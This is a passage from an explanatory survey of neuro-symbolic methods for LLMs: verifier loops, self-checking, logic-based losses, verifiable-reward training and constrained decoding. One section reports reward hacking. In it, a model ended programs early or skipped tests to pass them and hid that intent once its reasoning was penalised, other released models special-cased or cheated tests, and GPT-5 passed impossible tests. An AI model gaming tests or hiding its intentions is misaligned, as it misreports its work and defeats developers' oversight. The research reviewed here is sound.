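Even if a Python interpreter improves today's models, AI may not need symbolic parts, and the improvement may not last. Marcus made the strongest claim in 2020, writing that robust AI "must have the machinery of symbol-manipulation". If that means a separate symbolic component, nobody has shown that ability requires one. Human brains are networks too, and any symbols they use developed within those networks.

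The case for necessity is stronger where someone wants a guarantee. Chiatti and colleagues argue that symbolic assurances "will remain essential", and cite a result that the geometry that lets networks generalise also makes some false recall inevitable. That result would show that networks err, as people do, but not that every use needs a symbolic remedy. A simpler reason is that knowing an answer is right for every possible input requires a proof, and a proof is symbolic even when a network has found it. Most users of most software have never had such a guarantee and accept a low error rate.

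Belle and Marcus now make a more modest claim, that neuro-symbolic methods are the "most promising path" to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where people need explanations or structured knowledge. Researchers can test this comparison one symbolic component at a time by running the same model with and without the component, on the same budget, and counting the correct answers. By this test, a code tool helps with long addition, but that doesn't show that a planner or a type checker will help with some other task.

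How long a symbolic part stays useful depends on what it is for. If it makes up for a weakness in the LLM, such as losing track of a longer word problem, it becomes less useful as the weakness disappears, and o1-preview had already mostly overcome that one in 2024. A part that does exact work with little computation is more likely to stay useful. Even an LLM that never made a mistake in addition would use billions of operations where an adder uses a few dozen. A checker also stays useful as answers improve, because a user who receives a correct answer without a check still has to decide whether to believe it.

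## Why checking answers helps, and how much a flawed checker costs

In a propose-and-check loop, a program checks whether an LLM's answer is fit to use. The harness sends the task to the LLM and runs the checker on the candidate answer it gets back. If the checker accepts the candidate, the harness returns it. Otherwise, the harness prompts the LLM again, either with the original prompt alone or with the rejected answer and the checker's feedback added, until a candidate passes or the tries run out. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, puts the principle as "let the LLM propose, let the solver check". A coding agent uses this loop when it writes a program, runs the tests and fixes what fails.

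### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose that each try is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 0.89. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one right try. It is of little use by itself, because an answer picked at random from the ten is still right only 20% of the time. A sound and complete checker finds a right answer whenever there is one, which raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.89.

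Most checkers are neither sound nor complete. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability f, so that a complete checker has r = 1 and a sound one has f = 0. If a try is right with probability p, it is right and accepted with probability pr, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), which is the checker's precision.

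A checker with r = 1 and f = 0.05 accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Its precision is 0.83 when p = 0.2, but only 0.17 when p = 0.01. In the second case, 10,000 tries contain 100 right answers, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 495 pass. The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by r/f, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 5. A flawed checker is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks. To have the same precision at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.2, this one would have to accept no more than about 0.2% of wrong answers.

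More tries don't solve the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer after N tries is the precision multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts anything at all, which is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ with s = pr + (1 − p)f. For the hard task above, with p = 0.01, the formula gives these results:

| Tries | At least one try is right | The loop returns a right answer | The loop returns a wrong answer |
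|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% | 83% |

Extra tries make it more likely that the loop returns something, but the share of returned answers that are right stays at 17%.

Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a sound checker rejects half of the right answers, the system needs about twice as many tries but never returns a wrong answer. When there is only one try, though, a right answer that is rejected is lost. Iyengar examined an agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, with an LLM judging each proposed fix. With one attempt per problem, discarding the fixes that the judge doubted lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. With four or more attempts, a strict judge was worth using.

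### Hard problems and shared mistakes

The formula for k tries assumes that every problem is equally hard, and it can greatly overestimate coverage when they aren't. If p is 0.4 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, the average is still 0.2, but ten tries solve only about 50% of them instead of 89%. Real data show the same pattern. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because different models tend to fail on the same problems.

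Checkers share mistakes too. A third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed the final results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls improved results by 4.8 percentage points when the judges chose among 64 candidates.

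The overlap is worst when the mistake comes from the task itself or from one model's reading of it. A model that misunderstands what a program should do will write the wrong program and then write tests which that program passes. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a false premise and had model-written tests choose among 64 candidate programs. When a right program was available, going from 5 tests to 30 reduced how often the tests picked a wrong one by at most about three percentage points on one benchmark and not at all on the other. More tests from the same source add little, but a test from someone who read the task correctly could rule out the wrong program.

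### Repeated sampling in 2024

Two papers from 2024 shaped the debate. The optimistic one, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, another set of GitHub problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising over the whole range. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single try. Repeated tries could also be cheap. Five tries with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

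However, the 56% depends on using the benchmark's own tests as the checker, so the same tests picked the fix and decided whether it counted as solved. A programmer with a new bug rarely has tests that cover the fix. On MATH, where Brown and colleagues had no such checker, they chose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers by voting or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. As the number of tries grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best of these methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting picks the most common answer, so it cannot find a right answer that turns up once in a thousand tries.

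Even the convenient tests had faults. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, rerunning the tests on the same code could change the result. In the programming contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first posted as *Inference Scaling FLaws*, measured what happens when the checker and the grader differ. For HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, it used the few original tests as the checker and the many more tests in their extended versions as the grader. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the checker. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so they could not have caught up with GPT-4o even with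 unlimited tries.

They then scored the results, giving 1 point for a right program and subtracting 4 for a wrong one that passed. The best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even when computation was treated as free. The share of passing programs that were wrong also grew with the number of tries, even though every try is a fresh draw, because the easy problems pass within a few tries. The remaining problems are hard ones, where p is small and the precision formula gives its lowest values.

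In a later paper, Iyengar reports that the HumanEval tests pass 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass the tests, but it makes far fewer. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, the formula gives precisions of 97% and 88%. Because f depends on both the checker and the model, it has to be measured again when the model changes.

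### Can an LLM check its own answers?

Many tasks have no test suite or proof checker, and the simplest substitute is to ask the model whether its answer is right. This could work because checking is often easier than solving. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, for example, but checking a finished one takes a single pass. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, objects that this is a fact about algorithms, and that if an LLM retrieves plausible text instead of running an algorithm, there is no reason to expect it to check better than it solves.

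The early experiments supported this. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small graphs so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 alone solved 16. When it criticised its own answers and tried again, up to 15 times, it solved 1. When a sound checker criticised the answers instead, it solved about 40. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the self-criticism runs, but it rejected nearly all of them, usually because it cited a connection that didn't exist.

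In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It approved 30, and 5 of those were correct. It therefore approved about 4% of the correct colourings (r) and about 7% of the incorrect ones (f), so a colouring it approved was less likely to be correct than one chosen at random. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in an arithmetic puzzle and in planning. Kambhampati's group concluded that LLMs need sound external checkers, an arrangement it calls LLM-Modulo. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also found that self-correction without outside feedback sometimes made answers worse.

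Later models are much better at checking their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the models often corrected them as they continued. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro produce many answers and check each one itself, and this alone was enough for it to outperform OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning tasks. Kambhampati's general objection therefore no longer holds in its original form, although a model that checks fairly well is still not a sound checker.

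How much a check adds depends on which model does it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks and measured the gain from a checker as the checker's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Training a model to reason made it more likely to accept its own wrong answers, but also made it better at judging answers from other families.

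One likely reason is that reasoning models have already checked their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than with factual questions, since checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

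Developers can also train a model to check answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own and other models' solutions. But the results of learned checkers, like those of LLM judges, vary by task. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak checkers, gave 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% with LLM judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that using a learned checker to guide the search step by step helps when there are few samples but does worse than plain repeated sampling when there are many, because the checker discards promising lines of reasoning.

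### What an error message adds

A checker can return only a pass or fail, or it can also explain what went wrong, as a compiler does when it reports the faulty line. The loop uses the pass or fail result to choose which answer to return. An explanation can help only by making the next try more likely to be correct. Because a second try helps even without an explanation, measuring the explanation's effect requires comparing retries that use it with the same number of fresh tries.

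In the graph-colouring experiment, telling GPT-4 what was wrong with its answers had no measurable benefit. It solved about 40% of the problems whether the sound checker reported only failure, the first error or every error. It also reached 40% when it gave fifteen independent answers with no feedback.

Li and Li (2026) ran the most careful recent test in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*. They gave two models hard theorems to prove in Lean, along with different parts of the record of an earlier failed attempt, and allowed four tries with each prompt.

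| What the prompt contained besides the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 solved | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and another problem's error message | 26–27 | 12–16 |
| The error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

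Each model did much worse when shown its own failed proof, and DeepSeek-Prover copied the proof out again in 61% of its tries. Adding the right error message brought Qwen back only to roughly where a fresh start would have left it. A wrong message helped much less, so Qwen was using the content. Most of the recovery came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used syntax from an obsolete version of Lean, a mistake that can be identified very clearly in an error message. Repair also required much longer prompts. In a longer experiment with up to 64 tries, Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for fresh ones.

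Both models are mid-sized, and Qwen had its reasoning mode switched off. Li and Li also cite an agent that did better with step-by-step refinement than with repeated single attempts, but it used frontier models, library search and a managed history. Discarding a failed attempt is worth trying, but it isn't always better than refining it.

Other studies find that models repair code better when given better feedback, but they don't show that repair works better than starting again. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 57.9% of faulty programs with test results and 62.9% with advice from a simulated expert, but the expert had seen the correct solution. In *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), which tested repairs to code in the hardware language Verilog, compiler messages helped more than a bare request to correct the error, and the compiler with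 clearer messages helped more than the other.

Checking each rewrite can matter even when the diagnosis is good. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) used the same diagnosis and prompts to compare a repair loop that kept every rewrite with one that kept only those passing an acceptance test. The loop broke about as many specifications as it fixed without the test, but gained 12.3 points in one comparison when the test was added.

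Explanations seem to help most when they contain something the model doesn't know. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) ran two small models on 50 text adventure games with at most four calls per game. Replacing the raw error message with one that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised success by 44 and 42 points. Giving only the location and value barely helped, so the gain came from the list of alternatives. A checker that can list the permitted moves is already doing part of the model's job of proposing them.

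## Using rules and checkers to train a network

A propose-and-check loop doesn't change the LLM itself, so the checker has to keep rejecting the same bad answers. Developers can also use symbolic methods during training, to change the network's weights so that it gives fewer bad answers. One way is to write a logical rule into the loss, the number that training minimizes. The other is to have a checker score the network's outputs and to reinforce the ones that pass.

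### Logic in the loss

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) showed how to train a classifier to recognise handwritten digits using pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits. The system, also called DeepProbLog, joins a neural network to a short logic program. The network takes one image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains the rule that the two digits add up to the pair's total.

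Take a pair whose total is 3. Say the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 2, and gives the second image 0.2 for a 1 and 0.8 for a 2. Two combinations add up to 3, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. Because the formula contains only additions and multiplications, we can calculate how each digit probability affects the loss and backpropagate through the classifier. The combination 1 + 2 contributes 0.72 of the 0.74, or 97%. Training therefore pushes the probability that the first image is a 1 from 90% towards 97%, and the probability that the second is a 2 from 80% towards 97%. In effect, the rule converts one label for the pair into approximate labels for both images.

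This can work even when the network starts untrained, because some totals are unambiguous. Only 0 + 0 gives 0. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn to recognise ones from pairs that add up to 1, and so on up to 9.

DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. After a small change to the program, the same classifier could add three-digit numbers without further training, though somewhat less accurately, since there were more digits to misread. In another experiment, the program specified column addition from right to left, and the network only had to learn which digit to write and what to carry in each of the 200 possible cases for one column. After training on two-digit numbers, the system was 100% accurate on 64-digit numbers.

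The difficulty is the number of combinations, which is 100 for two digits but 10²⁰ for twenty. DeepProbLog avoids listing them by turning the rule into a logical formula and compiling that into a diagram whose branches share common parts. It then works through the diagram from the bottom up, adding the probabilities of alternatives and multiplying those of conditions that must all hold. The diagram can be small or enormous, depending on the formula. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) note in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that exact inference is intractable in general. Training DeepProbLog to sort took Manhaeve and colleagues 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

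Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add the rule to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Suppose that a network's outputs p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that n statements are true. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss for a rule α is

−log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pⱼ),

where the sum covers every combination of true and false statements that satisfies α, i runs over the true statements and j over the false ones. It measures how surprising it would be to satisfy the rule by drawing each statement at random with its own probability. Take the rule that exactly one of three classes is correct. Outputs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy it with probability 0.684, while three outputs of one third do so with probability 0.444. The penalty thus favours a definite answer, and it needs no label to do so.

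With 100 labelled digits and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, this penalty raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. An older penalty that only discourages undecided outputs reached 96.3%, so logic explains only part of the gain. When every image had a label, the rule made almost no difference.

Logic Tensor Networks also use a penalty, but they rely on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true and each connective is a simple arithmetic operation. This avoids the sum over combinations, but the result can depend on how the rule is written. If "and" means multiplication and "A" has a truth value of 0.5, then "A and A" has a value of 0.25, although it means the same as "A". Semantic loss gives equivalent rules the same value.

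DeepProbLog keeps its rule after training and applies it to every prediction. Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks use the rule only to adjust the weights, so the trained network can still break it.

### Reasoning shortcuts

All three methods compare only the final label with the truth, and a network can reach the right label from the wrong digits. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), where the label for two images of binary digits is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets the label right for all four possible pairs, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ. Its loss is as low as it can be even though it misreads every image, and training on more pairs with XOR labels won't help. Labelling the pairs with their sums would rule out this swap, because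 the network would read two 0s as two 1s and get 2 instead of 0.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues measured how often networks learn shortcuts in digit addition when the training data include every pair of digits. Among runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 96.7% learned a shortcut with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. The network in those runs processed both images together, so it could, for instance, exchange the left digit with the right. When it processed each image separately, no run learned a shortcut. Separate processing would not prevent shortcuts in the two-digit XOR problem, though, because a classifier that processes one image at a time can still swap 0 and 1.

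It also failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The table shows F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect) for sums and for individual digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog: sums / digits | Semantic loss: sums / digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums / digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
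| Digit labels and an entropy penalty | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Digit labels, entropy penalty and reconstruction | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted digit and some information about handwriting style, which is hard if the first network gives several digits the same label. The semantic-loss network misread practically every digit but still got nearly all the sums right, so checking only the sums would have missed the problem.

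The same thing happens with less artificial data. In one benchmark, a system must predict from dashcam pictures which driving actions are safe, using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as whether a pedestrian or a red light is present. Either one means stop, so a network can confuse the two and still choose the right action. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Training with labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

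Confused concepts cause errors when the rules change. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained systems on simulated traffic scenes and then tested them under rules for an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's action score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary neural network fell furthest, from 0.93 to 0.47. A network built on CLIP, a model already trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. The reason is unclear, because its concepts scored no better than those of the other systems.

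Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review ten remedies and recommend none for every case. Labeling the concepts is the most dependable remedy, but in the worst case someone must label every combination. Training on a well-chosen second task can also help. In the 2023 experiments, networks that learned only to add a few pairs of digits scored about 0 on the digits themselves, while networks that learned to add and multiply the same pairs scored 98 or more.

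Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. A tool by Bortolotti and colleagues uses a logic solver to count them. For XOR with three digits, it found 24 shortcuts when the training data contained every combination and 192 when the data contained only one. The method in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) tests whether the rules allow only the intended reading of the concepts, and adds constraints if they don't. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports far fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit task when the network is connected to the rules so that each output corresponds to exactly one logical statement.

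If a shortcut is unavoidable, the network should at least have low confidence in its concepts. Many systems cannot represent this uncertainty correctly because they treat the digits as independent. For an XOR pair with the label 1, the digits should have a 50% chance of being 0 and 1 and a 50% chance of being 1 and 0. If each digit is independently given a 50% chance of being 1, the pair 1 and 1 also gets a 25% chance, which contradicts the label. A method called BEARS gets around this by training five to ten networks that rely on different shortcuts and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

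### Rewards from a checker

Training a network through a rule works only if the rule is differentiable. Compilers and test suites don't qualify, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves their result unchanged. Reinforcement learning can still use them, because it needs only a score. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" with its Tülu 3 models in 2024. In this method, an LLM writes several answers to a training problem and a program scores each one. The program may compare a final number with the known answer, compile the code, run tests on it, or submit a proof to a proof assistant, as in the training of AlphaProof. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

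The version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models compares a group of answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is (r − m)/s, where r is its score and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two answers out of eight are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one right answer in only about 8% of groups of eight, so the training problems can't be too far beyond its current ability.

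DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained in this way without first imitating worked solutions. It earned rewards for matching exact answers, passing tests and following the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one answer per problem, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over many answers. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

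Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models solved more problems when given enough tries. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) found that longer training on more varied tasks could also increase how many problems models solve given many tries, so the limit may come from particular training runs rather than the method.

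In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models did not benefit in the same way. Some published gains, at least with Qwen models, probably came from behaviors the base model already had.

One score at the end of a long coding task also gives little indication of which steps were good. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for each step. A tool called Lanser-CLI gets its information from a language server, the program that supplies a code editor with error reports and the locations of definitions. It computes

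Φ = −0.5D + 0.4S + 0.1A,

where D is the number of reported errors and warnings, S runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a planned edit is safe to apply, and A, on the same scale, is the tool's confidence that it has found the code the agent means. The weights are examples. In the simplest case the reward is the change in Φ, less 0.5 if the tool reports a failure such as a conflicting edit. If planning to rename a function reduces D from 5 to 2, raises S from 0 to 1 and raises A from 0.70 to 0.94, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

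Because the reward depends on changes, an agent gains nothing by introducing three errors and then fixing them. It could still gain by deleting the faulty code, since an empty file has no errors, so Zhang intends the reward to supplement a test of whether the task succeeded. Zhang did not train a model with it, so nobody knows yet how much it helps.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model that deletes faulty code so that the rest compiles gets a perfect score without learning what the developer wanted, as in the XOR swap. An agent that can run and edit code has many more ways to do this, because it may be able to interfere with the tests themselves.

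*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that did this during training. It learned to end the program early with a code that signals success, before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the test software skip them. The researchers could detect these tricks because the model often described them in its written reasoning. When they penalised such reasoning, the model learned to leave its intentions out and went on exploiting the tests.

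Released models have shown milder forms of the same behaviour. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the expected outputs for particular tests instead of solving the general problem, and attributed this to reinforcement learning. In May it reported that the Claude 4 models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that invite them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so any pass is evidence of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. This shows that a model can be very good at programming and still prioritise passing tests over following instructions, though it doesn't show that training on tests caused the cheating.

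A flawed checker can do more damage in training than in a propose-and-check loop. Suppose again that it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right 1% of the time, 83% of the answers that earn a reward are wrong. Those answers are a nuisance in a loop, but training teaches the model to produce more of them. The checker is also likely to accept a larger share of wrong answers as the model learns which mistakes get through. DeepSeek cited this kind of exploitation as a reason not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning.

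### Whether a trained model still needs the checker

A low loss on the training data does not guarantee that a network will handle a new input correctly. Chiatti and colleagues make this point about networks that predict missing facts in a database. Training makes true facts more likely to score well, but only checking the predictions afterwards can remove every one that breaks the database's rules, such as a rule about which types of things a relation may connect.

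Reinforcement learning leaves fewer wrong answers for a checker to catch. If training raises a model's first-try accuracy from 20% to 95%, the same checker still stops 19 out of every 20 wrong answers. But it raises the accuracy of accepted answers only from 95% to 99.7%, a much smaller gain than before training.

That calculation assumes that the checker is equally good at catching the trained model's mistakes. It probably isn't if the same tests supplied the reward, because the mistakes that remain after training tend to be the ones those tests miss. A sound proof assistant doesn't have this weakness, because it never accepts a proof of a false theorem, however the model was trained.

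Often a checker can be used only during training, because training problems come with known answers and users' questions don't. Training can then give the network some of the checker's benefit on questions that can't be checked. Yang and colleagues describe related work that trains LLMs on the recorded steps of logic solvers and planners, so that the models can imitate these tools without running them. But when a check is available after training and takes a second, as compiling a small program does, there is little reason to stop using it.

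Another reason to keep the symbolic part is that rules can change. A developer can update a rule by editing one line of a DeepProbLog program, whereas a network that learned the old rule through a training penalty has to be retrained. The edit helps only if the network classifies its inputs correctly, so a new rule about red lights is of no use if the network can't recognize them.

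## Blocking invalid code while the model writes it

A compiler or test suite usually checks a program only once it is finished. If the LLM misused a variable in the third line, it has already built the rest of the program around that mistake. Constrained decoding applies formal rules during generation by blocking, at each step, the tokens that would break them. It does not change the network's weights, and it guarantees that the output follows the rules if the model finishes generating it.

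### One token at a time

Ordinary generation draws each token at random according to the LLM's probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a program, called a constrainer, that tests each token before it joins the text. The constrainer keeps the token only if the text so far, with that token added, could still be completed into something valid. Otherwise, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and draws again. It allows the token that ends the text only when the text is already valid.

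An ordinary compiler can't do this job because it checks whether a program is valid now, and nearly every unfinished program is invalid. For example, a compiler reports an error for "let total =", although adding a number after the equals sign would make the line valid. Software that relied on the compiler would block almost everything the model wrote.

It is fairly easy to test whether a text can still be completed in a way that follows the rules for brackets and commas, but such rules catch few of the mistakes that LLMs make in code. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that only 6% of the compilation errors in LLM-written TypeScript were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that needs text, so the researchers built a constrainer for types.

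### Completing parseInt(num

In one of their examples, a model is writing a function that takes a string and converts it to a number called num, and it has got as far as "parseInt(num". In TypeScript, parseInt accepts only a string. A syntax check would rule out a semicolon here, because the bracket is still open, but it would accept three other bad continuations. Adding "ber" makes the name "number", which hasn't been declared. Adding "()" calls a number as if it were a function. Adding ", 10)", as CodeLlama 34B did, passes a number where parseInt needs a string. A valid continuation is ".toString()", which turns the number into a string.

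Mündler and colleagues tell these apart with a prefix automaton. An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves between states according to what it reads. Each state in theirs records which part of the program is being read, which names have been declared and what type is required. In a prefix automaton, every reachable state has some path to a valid finished program, so the program can still be completed as long as at least one state remains after the latest character.

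Building such an automaton requires knowing which types can be reached from the current one. After "parseInt(num", the current type is number and the required type is string. The constrainer searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations, such as accessing a member, calling a function or applying an operator. Number has a member toString, and calling it returns a string, so the model may write ".toString".

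This search might never end, because functions have members that return further functions. The constrainer therefore skips types more complicated than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type it hasn't yet explored. This shortcut keeps the method sound, since every path it finds is real, but makes it incomplete, since it can miss a path and block a valid program. The prototype also doesn't support user-defined classes, most imports or the use of a function before its declaration. It has about 11,000 lines of code, while the TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000.

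The extra work is tolerable because the model rarely needs correcting. With the smallest model tested, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time. Median generation time rose by about 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other. Checking every possible token at every step, as earlier systems did, exceeded the five-minute limit on every problem.

### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

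Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that had failed to compile. The type constraint removed more than half of the compilation errors in the writing and translation tasks. A perfect syntax constraint would have removed less than a tenth of the compilation errors in newly written functions.

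The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms for writing and translation. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% when writing HumanEval functions. The constraint could improve this result only slightly, because only 17 of the model's 636 programs had failed to compile. Repair improved by 37% on average, because every repair task started from a program that didn't compile and the models were poor at fixing such programs. Gemma 2 2B repaired 11.6% of the HumanEval programs correctly without the constraint and 20.9% with it.

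Correcting one token can also fix the logic. In one case, DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop that searched for the largest divisor of a number but returned nothing if it found none. The constrainer blocked the function from ending there, and the model added a line returning 1. Across both benchmarks, the constraint made 21 of Qwen's newly written programs compile, and 15 of them passed their tests.

### The retest in 2026

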